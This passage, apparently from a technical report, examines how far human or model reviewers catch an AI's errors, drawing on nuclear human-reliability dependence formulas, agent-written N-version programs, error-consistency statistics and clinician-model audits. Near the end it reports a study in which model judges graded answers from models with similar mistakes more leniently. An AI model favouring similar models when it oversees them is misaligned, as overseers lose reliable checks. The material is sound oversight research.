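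The model is useful for deciding what to improve. Halving the AI's error rate on ordinary cases lowers the pair's error rate by only 0.002 percentage points, because the AI makes few errors on these cases and the reviewer already catches nearly all of them. Halving it on hard cases lowers the pair's error rate by 0.3 points. Even with a perfect AI, the pair would still have an error rate of 1.45%, all from the reviewer overturning correct answers.

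A positive d(x) does not prove that the machine misled anyone, because cases within a class still differ in difficulty, and the machine may fail on the harder ones, where the person would have struggled anyway. Missing output can also do harm, as when an operator overlooks a danger because the computer raised no alarm. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) use this example in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* and warn that the usual term, "over-reliance", may reflect a misunderstanding of what is going on.

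### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen and were then tested on a million random inputs.

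Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the ratio of about 10 in 1986, but it does not show how similar the failing programs were. The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems, so using a different system did not prevent identical failures.

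The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points. Two of the fifteen conditions instead require the smallest circle that encloses the points. The two circles differ when the triangle has an obtuse angle, because the smallest enclosing circle then has the longest side as its diameter. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis does not fit this well. They found a real ambiguity behind only two conditions, which concern angles, and they class the circle mistake as an implementation error.

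The angle conditions are the closest example in these experiments of a case that is hard for both people and machines. In 1986, four students compared cosines instead of angles. In 2026, programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compared a complementary angle with its own threshold. Both shortcuts are correct in exact arithmetic, but both failed on borderline inputs because of rounding.

Ron and colleagues also simulated majority voting among all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, much of the gain comes from one very bad program, which two good programs can easily outvote. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all failures by single programs. Without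 it, the average program failed about 173 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered many more tasks. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Each program was a single answer to a prompt, written without the tools an agent has. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance, and on tests of extreme or unusual inputs, 71.8% did.

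Majority voting brought little benefit. Average reliability (the share of problems on which every test passed) rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the gains were only 27% and 24% of that benchmark, so mixing models helped. Varying the prompt did almost nothing. Even the best pairing of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of its stronger member alone.

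Different failures often had the same cause. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failed tests among 34 flawed programs, but most of the programs contained the same reasoning error. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the layout mattered. A team that judged diversity by counting failure patterns would have overestimated it.

Both studies compare the observed overlap with a baseline in which every test is equally hard. Some of the excess overlap therefore comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, and some may come from weaknesses that the models share because they learned from similar data. Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary and extreme tests separately to reduce the effect of difficulty, but acknowledge that it may still vary within each type. The source of the overlap matters little when two models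 check each other, because errors escape either way. It matters much more when the reviewer is human, because someone who does not share the models' training could catch errors caused by a shared weakness but may do no better on cases that are hard for everyone.

Both studies are good evidence that using different vendors, languages and prompts doesn't make AI systems independent. But neither included a person, and both measured how often programs fail together, not how often a reviewer misses a fault in someone else's program. They therefore don't provide a value for the covariance between a model's errors and its reviewer's. Ron and colleagues used the 1986 specification, so if the students' programs still exist, someone could run them and the agents' programs on the same million inputs. That would measure how often human and machine authors fail on the same cases, though not how well either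 would check the other's work.

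## Dependence between successive human errors in nuclear risk analysis

A reviewer usually acts after the AI, so the reviewer's mistake is the second of two in a row. Nuclear risk analysts have estimated the probability of such sequences since the 1970s, in a field called human reliability analysis. They assume that a person is more likely to fail at a task if the previous task went wrong, so they raise the probability of the second error. If the first error is an AI's wrong answer and the second is the reviewer's failure to notice it, the raised probability is the conditional miss probability.

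Most analysts take the adjustment for dependence from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft for comment of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final edition followed in 1983.

### Why analysts raise the second probability

One of Swain and Guttmann's examples has three tasks in a row, with error probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all three wrong is 1.5 in 100 million, which they call unbelievably low for most human activities. When they assume low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two, the chance becomes about 2.7 in 100,000, nearly 1,800 times as high.

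The usual explanation for this dependence is that people who haven't noticed a mistake keep acting as if everything were in order. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, sums up this assumption as "error begets error" and notes that it takes a significant break in events to change the crew's mindset.

Swain and Guttmann also discuss one person checking another's work. They prefer to measure how often the checker fails when the other person has made an error. Without such data, an analyst may know only how accurately the checker does the same job, and has to start from that figure. If both people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the chance of an uncaught error is the square of one person's error rate. Swain and Guttmann call this situation "most unusual". They also think a checker is unlikely to miss every error, so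 the chance of an uncaught error normally lies between that square and one person's error rate.

### Five levels and one formula

THERP divides the range between those extremes into five levels. In the formulas below, k is the basic error probability, the chance of the second error if the first has no effect on it. The last column sets k to 5%, the reviewer's reference miss rate from the earlier example.

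| Level of dependence | Probability of the second error | Result if k is 1% | Risk reduction factor if k is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6.0% | 10.3 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15.1% | 5.4 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | 1.9 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Even low dependence keeps the probability of the second error above 5%, however good the person is. Someone who would otherwise fail only once in 10,000 attempts still gets a probability of 5.01%, and further training would barely change the estimate.

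Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as a single formula:

P(second error, given the first) = a + (1 − a)k

Here a is the degree of dependence, a weight that moves the probability from k towards 1. It is 0% for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete.

The algebra is the same as in the beta-factor calculation for a reviewer, with *a* in place of beta. The 20% beta in that example falls between moderate and high dependence, and the 49% from the mammography experiment almost exactly matches high dependence.

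In principle, someone could measure beta by tracing each error to its cause, whereas the degree of dependence is a weight that an analyst picks after considering the situation. Trials that show reviewers wrong AI answers can replace that judgement with a measurement, and Swain and Guttmann say that analysts should use data instead of their model wherever data exist.

### Choosing a level

Swain and Guttmann give no fixed rules for choosing between low, moderate and high dependence, but they advise analysts to assume more dependence when the tasks are close together in space and time, when the people involved see the tasks as parts of one job, and when those people are similar in training, status and responsibility. An analyst who can't decide between two levels should use the higher one.

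They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it up again in the same way, the two attempts have high dependence. Adding from the bottom up the second time lowers the dependence, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic essentially independent. But even after a day, the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction again, so dependence there is still high or complete.

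In another version of the example, a firm prepares the return from the customer's own records. If the customer supplies a wrong but believable expense, the firm cannot check it, and the dependence is complete. Likewise, a reviewer may see only the AI's summary of a patient's record. If the summary leaves out an allergy, they will approve the drug that the patient is allergic to, however careful they are. They might still catch a bad conclusion drawn from an accurate summary, so the level of dependence for one reviewer can vary with the kind of error. Suppose 30% of the AI's errors are in the summary and the rest have low dependence. With a reference miss rate of 5%, the reviewer misses about 37% of all errors, for a risk reduction factor of 2.7.

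Errors that look strange are also easier to catch. Swain and Guttmann consider a technician who sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. If the setup error is small, they judge that the technician will adjust the first instrument without suspicion, but will become suspicious 90% of the time when the second also needs adjusting. If the error is large, the technician will be suspicious 90% of the time at the first instrument and, if not, 99% of the time at the second. All three instruments therefore end up wrong after 10% of small setup errors and 0.1% of large ones. These figures are judgements, which Swain and Guttmann preferred to their own five levels of dependence in this case. An AI model's plausible mistakes are like the small setup errors, and so are harder for a reviewer to catch.

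Some later methods use a checklist. Ahn, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, ask five yes-or-no questions about a pair of actions and assume dependence if at least two answers are yes. The table applies the questions to an AI and two possible reviewers.

| Question | Reviewer reads the AI's answer and summary at once, on the same screen | Reviewer reads the original record the next day, in another system |
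|---|---|---|
| Same crew? | No | No |
| Same cues? | Yes | Yes |
| Cues in the same step of the procedure? | Yes | No |
| Only seconds or minutes apart? | Yes | No |
| Same location? | Yes | No |

The checklist correctly flags the reviewer who relies on the AI's summary. It clears the other reviewer, which is too lenient if the original record contains the error, like the wrong patient weight in the earlier example. In human review, shared cues can be enough to cause complete dependence, so a yes to the question about shared cues should count on its own.

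Experience in the nuclear industry also suggests being careful about what the reviewer sees. Watson and Sides (2018) write in *Check Mate* that safety cases may claim credit for human checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. One common flaw is a procedure that passes information from the first person to the second before the check, so that the second person expects a particular result and overlooks the error. At a British nuclear site, they found that two-person checks had become superficial, and that staff relied on someone else to spot mistakes and hesitated to challenge people who outranked them. This hesitation complicates Swain and Guttmann's advice that similarity increases dependence, because a difference in status can also make a checker less independent. A reviewer who thinks the AI knows more than they do may defer to it in the same way.

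### Where the weights came from

Swain and Guttmann chose the weights to give believable answers. They first considered a logarithmic scale. For two tasks that each have a 0.3% error probability, low dependence on this scale would have given a 1.3% chance of the second error after the first, and about a 4 in 100,000 chance of both, which they thought unrealistically low. They also tried even spacing, at roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, but this made low dependence too different from none. They settled on 5%, about 15% and 50%, called these "interim values", and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem.

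Yang and Park report that analysts have now used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the values had no documented technical basis and the handbook itself recommended revising them. They propose estimating the degree of dependence from experiments. Let w be the number of trials in which the first action failed, and m the number in which both actions failed. The second action then failed in a share m/w of the trials where the first one had. Setting this equal to a + (1 − a)k and solving for a gives:

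a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

If the result is negative, Yang and Park set it to zero.

The formula works equally well for an AI and its reviewer. In the earlier beta-factor example, the AI made 200 errors, the reviewer missed 48 of them and the reference miss rate was 5%. The estimate is (48 − 10) / 190, or 20%, which is the beta assumed in the example.

Yang and Park applied it to students raising a reactor's power from 2% to 50% on a simplified nuclear plant simulator. They chose students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimated degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, above the 5% that THERP assigns to low dependence.

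These estimates are too weak to replace the old values. In each of the eight pairs, both actions failed in only one or two of 12 to 16 trials. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed at one step and then at the next. For another pair, five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second, giving an estimate of about 20%. The exact 95% confidence interval for that estimate is about 0.5% to 72%, which is compatible with low, moderate or high dependence.

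Yang and Park also use mismatched trial counts for one pair of actions, combining a joint failure count from 15 trials with a 25% failure rate for the first action. A quarter of 15 isn't a whole number, so the rate must come from a different set of trials, probably 4 failures in 16. With so few failures, the mismatch changes the result by several percentage points.

The basic error probability, k, is a bigger problem. Yang and Park assumed it was 0.1%, a standard value from another method, because they believed earlier errors had already influenced every action in the experiment. But in the eight example pairs the students failed the first action between 6% and 33% of the time, so 0.1% is probably much too low for them. If students would fail the second action 20% of the time anyway, an observed rate of 20% shows no dependence. An observed rate of 53% would then give a degree of dependence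 of 42%, not the 53% that Yang and Park calculated. A developer estimating dependence for human reviewers can avoid this problem by testing the same reviewers on errors from other sources.

Yang and Park also looked for conditions that predict stronger dependence. Dependence was lower when two actions took place in different areas of the display, as THERP's guidance suggests. It was higher when the actions called for different kinds of mental work, such as gathering information and then carrying out a step. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs are consecutive parts of one continuous task. The regression explains only 36.5% of the variation, and the same students and actions appear in several pairs, so the evidence for either pattern is thin. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary.

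### What causes the dependence

Swain and Guttmann distinguished between direct dependence, where the result of one task affects the next, and dependence from a common cause such as stress. They didn't find the distinction very useful in practice. They wrote that in one sense almost all dependence between human actions has a common cause, because a first error usually influences a second one through the person's state of mind.

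Boring goes further and argues that shared conditions, not the first error, cause the dependence. Analysts use the term performance shaping factors for conditions that make errors more likely, such as stress, fatigue and poor procedures. A crew under stress may make two mistakes in a row because the stress affected both tasks. The second mistake would then have been just as likely if the crew had got the first task right.

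The effects of these conditions also change over time, according to Boring. Stress takes time to build up after something goes wrong, and it persists after the cause is gone. One condition can worsen another, as when a complex task increases workload, which increases stress. A fixed level of dependence between two errors doesn't account for these changes and interactions.

Boring adds that Swain and Guttmann meant their dependence levels for the small steps within one failure, such as the steps of a single procedure, while analysts now routinely apply them between separate failures. He doesn't claim that this gives wrong results.

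Ahn and colleagues built a method on Boring's idea and tried it on a 2002 leak in a South Korean reactor. They modelled how operators' stress and fatigue changed over time, and let both affect every later action, whether or not the earlier ones had succeeded. Four of the five operator actions began within about half an hour of one another. In the model, stress from these actions lasted at most about four and a half hours, so it did not affect the fifth, which began ten hours into the event. Ahn and colleagues showed that such a calculation is possible, but they assumed figures where data were missing and did not test the predictions.

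Shared conditions can make one error appear to cause another. In the earlier example of ordinary and hard cases, the reviewer missed 23% of the AI's errors, compared with 3.9% overall, only because both found the same cases hard. For those figures, Yang and Park's formula gives a degree of dependence of 20%, although neither the AI nor the reviewer influenced the other. Some of the dependence Yang and Park found among students could arise in the same way, because a student who struggles with the simulator is more likely to fail at several steps.

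Boring's argument only partly applies to human review. An AI system doesn't share a reviewer's stress or fatigue, so the shared conditions are mostly features of the case, such as a poor image or an ambiguous request. These features can explain why the mammography readers who never saw the software's output tended to miss the same cancers as the software. They don't explain why the readers who did see it missed even more of those cancers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the software's error directly affected the readers. Boring deliberately left this effect out of the model.

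### Two newer methods

The NRC's newer method concentrates on how the first error changes the situation for the second. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, describe three steps:

1. The analyst checks whether the two actions share functions or systems, location, personnel, closeness in time, or procedures. This may show that the errors are independent or completely dependent, and then the analysis stops.
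2. Otherwise, the analyst can make a quick estimate. Each way in which the first failure might affect the second gets a low, medium or high probability, unless there is a good reason to discount it.
3. For a more precise answer, the analyst recalculates the second error's probability from the start, with the changed circumstances included. These might be less time, an extra task or a misleading picture of the plant.

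The quick estimate combines its probabilities in the same way as THERP. If the second error has a basic probability P₂ and there is one effect with probability Pd, the result is Pd + (1 − Pd)P₂, which is the earlier formula with Pd as the degree of dependence. It improves on THERP because the analyst gives a reason for each part of the weight. Suppose a reviewer has a reference miss rate of 5%, and an analyst assigns 10% to the influence of the AI's summary and 5% to time pressure that the AI's error creates. The combined weight is 14.5%, and the conditional miss probability is 18.8%. Removing the summary would lower that probability to 9.75%, so the analyst can estimate the benefit of the change. The accuracy of these results still depends on the analyst's 10% and 5% estimates.

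Kichline and colleagues also separate three ways the first failure can do harm. It can change the situation itself, leave people with a wrong understanding, or use up staff, tools or other resources that the next action needs. The method counts only increases in the second error's probability, so it leaves out the chance that an operator becomes more careful after a mistake. Swain and Guttmann also left this out, because they thought it was rare in power plants. A reviewer who has recently caught a serious AI error might well check the next answers more closely, but a safety case would need evidence of that.

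The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) instead models the shared cause. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version of the method, which EPRI released in 2025. Traditional analyses go through every combination of human errors that could lead to an accident, often thousands or tens of thousands, and treat each as dependent unless the analyst can justify otherwise. EPRI's analysts first look for believable reasons why a whole group of actions might fail, such as a crew misjudging how urgently a pump's seals need cooling. They write a short account of how this would happen and add it to the risk model as a single event that makes every action in the group fail. Engineers model common-cause failures of equipment in much the same way.

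The method gives two ways to estimate the probability that a shared misunderstanding defeats every action. If the same misunderstanding explains each action's failure, and the probabilities of failing through misunderstanding are within about a factor of ten of each other, the analyst uses the lowest one. A shared cause that defeats every action can't be more likely than the least likely of those failures. Otherwise the analyst estimates the probability separately, with the same method used for the individual errors. The model also includes a small minimum probability for combinations of errors that nobody has foreseen.

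Using the lowest probability would be very strict for human review. If the AI errs on 2% of cases and the reviewer misses 5% of errors, the probability that both fail would be set at 2%, and the review would get no credit for reducing risk. The rule also fits review poorly, because a reviewer's general miss rate is not the probability of one particular misunderstanding. The separate estimate suits review better. A safety team could describe a specific shared cause, such as an outdated guideline that both the model and the reviewer follow, and estimate how often it would lead both to the same wrong answer.

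In April 2026 a peer review found no fundamental flaws in EPRI's method, but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the groups. Identifying them is also the hardest step to apply to an AI system. Nuclear analysts can work through written procedures and known accident sequences, but people reviewing a new AI model may not know which misunderstandings they share with it until both have made the same mistake.

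## Measuring how far human and model errors overlap

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that measures how often a clinician and a model make mistakes on the same cases when each works alone. The clinician records a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the model's, and a fixed version of the model gets the same information. Evaluators then mark both against a reference standard chosen in advance.

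### The four-cell table

Each case then falls into one of four cells. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases, the cells look like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

In 80 cases the model could correct the clinician, and in 60 it could mislead a clinician who was right. In another 15, both are wrong. Overall accuracy does not show these differences. Amoei and colleagues point out that two models can both be right 90% of the time even though one fails exactly where clinicians fail and the other catches what they miss.

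If a person checks the model, the column of 75 model errors matters most. The clinicians got 15 of those cases (20%) wrong. If they missed the model's errors in exactly the cases they got wrong themselves, the risk reduction factor would be 5, rather than the 10.5 expected if the errors were independent. If the model checks the clinician, the row of 95 clinician errors matters most. The model got 15.8% of those cases wrong, compared with 7.5% overall, so its factor is 6.3 rather than 13.3. The dependence ratio is 2.1 in both directions.

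The table also has to be kept up to date. Suppose a new version of the model reduces the errors that clinicians don't share from 60 to 20, but still makes the same 15 that they do. The model's error rate falls from 7.5% to 3.5%, but the model and the clinicians are still both wrong on 1.5% of cases. The clinicians now err on 15 of the model's 35 errors, or 43%, up from 20%. Multiplying the new error rate by the old 20% in a safety case would give an estimate of 0.7% of cases with uncaught errors, less than half the actual 1.5%. Amoei and colleagues call this kind of change complementarity drift, and recommend repeating the audit after any material change to the model.

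### Four ways to summarise the overlap

Researchers usually summarize the table with one number. The simplest is the double-fault rate, the share of cases that both parties get wrong, which is 1.5% here. It equals the escape probability if the person misses exactly those model errors on which they would also have been wrong. This rate alone isn't enough to tell whether errors are linked, because two parties who each err independently on 12.2% of cases would also have a double-fault rate of 1.5%. Amoei and colleagues therefore compare it with the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent, and suggest that a site could refuse to deploy the model if the rate is more than 1.2 times the expected rate. They would set a tighter limit for cases where a mistake could do serious harm.

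The correlation coefficient takes the excess over independence and rescales it. Write h for the human's error rate, m for the model's and J for the double-fault rate:

correlation = (J − hm) / √(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

The measure of overlap between human and model errors is 0.10 in the audit. A value of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the human and the model fail on exactly the same cases.

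Error consistency is agreement between two decision-makers on which cases they get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement their accuracies alone would produce. It applies a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) to whether each answer was correct:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The clinician and the model agree in this sense on the 845 cases both got right and the 15 both got wrong, so the observed agreement is 86.0%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.905 × 0.925 + 0.095 × 0.075, or 84.4%, of cases. Kappa is therefore (86.0 − 84.4) / (100 − 84.4), which is also 0.10.

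Kappa counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure for language models that corrects this. It uses the kappa formula, but the observed agreement is the probability that the two parties choose the same option, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is calculated by assuming that each party spreads its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A model gives a probability for each option, while a person usually gives one answer, which counts as a probability of 1.

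Suppose each case in the audit offers four possible diagnoses. If the clinician and the model chose the same wrong diagnosis in all 15 shared errors, CAPA would be 0.13. If they always chose different ones, it would be 0.03. Kappa is 0.10 either way, although comparing their answers would expose all 15 errors when the diagnoses differ and none when they match. The assumption that errors are spread evenly across the wrong diagnoses is a rough one. If one wrong diagnosis is especially tempting, two people who have never met will often both choose it, and CAPA will count that as similarity.

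### Why a low score can go with a weak check

The clinicians' risk reduction factor is less than half of what independence predicts, even though the audit's scores are only 0.10 on scales that both run up to 1. Kappa would be only about 0.02 at the 1.2 limit that Amoei and colleagues suggest.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a helpful way to read kappa. Imagine that one party copies the other's result on some share of cases, and works independently on the rest. If both parties have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. Nobody has to copy anything for the formula to hold. If both have the error rate e, it follows that:

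P(human wrong, given that the model is wrong) = κ + (1 − κ)e

This is the nuclear analysts' formula for a second human error, with kappa as the degree of dependence. A kappa of 0.10 falls between their low and moderate levels. Its effect depends on how good the two parties are:

| Error rate of each party | Human also wrong on the model's errors | Risk reduction factor if independent | Risk reduction factor if κ is 0.10 |
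|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 |

With this kappa the factor can't reach 10, however rarely the two parties err.

Kappa is even harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. Suppose a model errs on 1% of cases and its reviewer, working alone, errs on 20%, including every case the model gets wrong. The reviewer would be no use as a check on the model, but kappa is only 0.08 and the correlation between their errors is only 0.20. Kappa can't be any higher at these error rates, because the reviewer also makes many errors that the model doesn't. Klein and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where one party is perfect, kappa is always zero.

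The four counts avoid this problem, and a published kappa can be converted back into them if the two error rates are also available. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, show that kappa is a rescaled covariance between the two parties' results. Rearranging their formula gives:

J = hm + κ × (1 − expected agreement) / 2

For the audit, this gives 0.71% + 0.79% = 1.5%, as in the table. Dividing J by m gives 20%, the figure a safety case needs.

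### What the image experiments found

Error consistency comes from vision research on whether people and neural networks recognise objects in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared ten people with sixteen standard image-recognition networks and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The largest test used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

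On those pictures, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. People and ResNet-50, a standard network, had an average kappa of 0.068. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. Better networks' errors did not overlap more with people's on these pictures. AlexNet, from 2012, had a kappa of 0.080 with people, slightly higher than CORnet-S had.

These results suggest that a person would be a better check on such a network than another network would. They don't show how much better, because Geirhos and colleagues designed the measure to compare strategies and the benefit also depends on the two error rates. Their test with ordinary photographs, which people and networks both got right about 96% of the time, is closer to the conditions in which an organisation would deploy a model, but only two people took part.

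Klein and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2020 paper, added confidence intervals to a larger 2021 data set from the same line of work. It covers 52 networks, 17 kinds of image distortion and usually four to six people per condition. The data still showed that people's errors are more like one another's than like the networks', but many of the differences between networks did not hold up. In Brain-Score, a well-known ranking that uses the same human data, any of the top ten networks could be the second most human-like. Part of the gap between people and networks could also come from accuracy, because two people usually have similar accuracies, which allows a higher kappa.

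For stable estimates, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per party and an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. This complicates a safety case, because a reviewer who is right 98% of the time in real use would have to take a much harder test, and the miss rate on unusually hard cases doesn't carry over to the ordinary mix. Kappa from such a test is better evidence about whether the two parties find the same things difficult than about how many errors will go uncaught.

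Networks have since overtaken people on many of these tests. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best person overall, but kappa between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That is plausible, but a gap in accuracy can itself lower kappa.

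Some of the newest models make human-like errors. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared them with already public answers from ten people. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 had a kappa with people of at least 0.489, the average between two people. The highest values were 0.54 to 0.59, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The typical model among the other 30 had a kappa of about 0.38, or 78% of the human figure.

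The 2020 figure of 0.07 comes from pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, and the 2026 figure of 0.59 comes from silhouettes, so the two do not establish a trend. Even in 2020, more accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes. The sample is also small, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human average, so Athreya and Malladi claim only parity.

If a model's errors overlap with people's as much as people's errors overlap with each other's, a human is a poor check on the model. If two people each recognise 71.9% of the silhouettes, the average for the ten, and have a kappa of 0.489, one would be wrong on about 63% of the silhouettes that the other got wrong, compared with 28% overall. The risk reduction factor would be 1.6, compared with 3.6 if their errors were independent.

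### Physicians and language models on the same cases

The largest comparison on a language task is in medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave a ranked list of five. An answer counted as a miss if the correct diagnosis was not in the top five.

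Physicians missed the diagnosis 49% of the time, and the models missed it 34% to 54% of the time. When a model missed it, individual physicians also missed it in 62% to 70% of cases, well above their overall 49%. They listed the diagnosis in the other 30% to 38%. Zöller and colleagues rightly emphasise these cases, because adding one physician to any of the models improved its accuracy.

These ranges are enough to reconstruct an approximate four-cell table for the model with the fewest misses. The physician and the model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, only the physician missed it in 25%, and only the model missed it in 10%. Both listed it in the other 41%. The table below compares these figures with the invented audit.

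| | Invented audit | Vignettes, model with the fewest misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong | 9.5% | 49% |
| Model wrong | 7.5% | 34% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | 24% |
| Both wrong if independent | 0.71% | 17% |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Clinician wrong on the model's errors | 20% | 70% |
| Dependence ratio | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Kappa is nearly three times as high for the vignettes as for the audit, but the dependence ratio is lower. The ratio can't rise much above 2 when a physician misses half of the cases. Assuming independence would overstate the risk reduction factor more in the audit, although comparing the two settings by kappa alone would suggest the opposite.

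Zöller and colleagues also pooled the lists of five physicians into one. The pooled list missed 22% of diagnoses overall but 35% to 45% of those that a model had missed. Extra physicians therefore caught many more of the models' errors, although the dependence ratio rose to between 1.6 and 2.0. This is some evidence against a hard floor at the single physician's miss rate, which the mammography data had left possible. The 35% to 45% isn't a floor either, because pooling can drop a correct diagnosis that only one physician listed.

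When two models were both wrong, they put the same incorrect diagnosis first more often than a physician and a model that were both wrong. This illustrates the difference between CAPA and kappa. Physicians and models tend to fail on the same cases but give different wrong answers, so comparing their answers would often reveal an error without revealing the correct diagnosis.

The percentages are unlikely to hold in a clinic. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and nearly three-fifths of the physicians were still in training. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, which would leave out many routine ones. A physician who entered only one diagnosis also had less chance of including the correct one than a model that always gave five. As of October 2026, Amoei and colleagues knew of no published four-cell table for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on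 a hospital's own cases.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares diagnoses by physicians, a clinical system called Doctorina and four other language models on a much smaller set of 150 primary-care cases. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 64% of the simplest cases and 37% of the most complex. All five AI systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who answered missed it too.

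Cases that all five systems missed are likely to be the hardest in the set, so seven out of eight is not an estimate of how often physicians miss a particular model's errors. Doctorina missed 27 cases, and at least one of the other models was right in 19 of those.

Cases that everyone gets wrong may also be explained by a mistaken reference diagnosis, which would inflate any of the measures. Suppose that in 5 of the 15 shared errors in the invented audit, the clinician and the model were both right. The true number of shared errors would be 10, compared with 6.3 expected under independence, and the dependence ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.6. A reference standard with mistakes in 0.5% of cases would account for about half of the apparent excess. Evaluators can reduce this problem by re-examining every case in the "both wrong" cell.

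The opposite mistake is harder to find. If the experts who set the reference standard share a misconception with the clinicians and the model, the audit records a shared error as a shared success, and nothing in the table marks the case for review.

### Whether errors converge as models improve

There is evidence that language models make more similar errors as their accuracy rises. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models given extra training to follow instructions.

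These models are more than eighteen months old, and no people took part, so the trend shows that a second model may become a weaker check on the first, but not that a person will. The silhouette results are the closest evidence on people and models, and they are mixed. More accurate models tended to have somewhat more human-like errors, but the rank correlation was only 0.38, and 30 of the 34 models that were more accurate than people were still less like people than people are like one another.

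Goel and colleagues also tested whether the overlap between two models' errors when they work alone predicts how one grades the other. Nine models judged whether other models' written answers to difficult exam questions were correct, without access to the answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, a judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

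## Measuring how often reviewers miss the errors an AI actually makes

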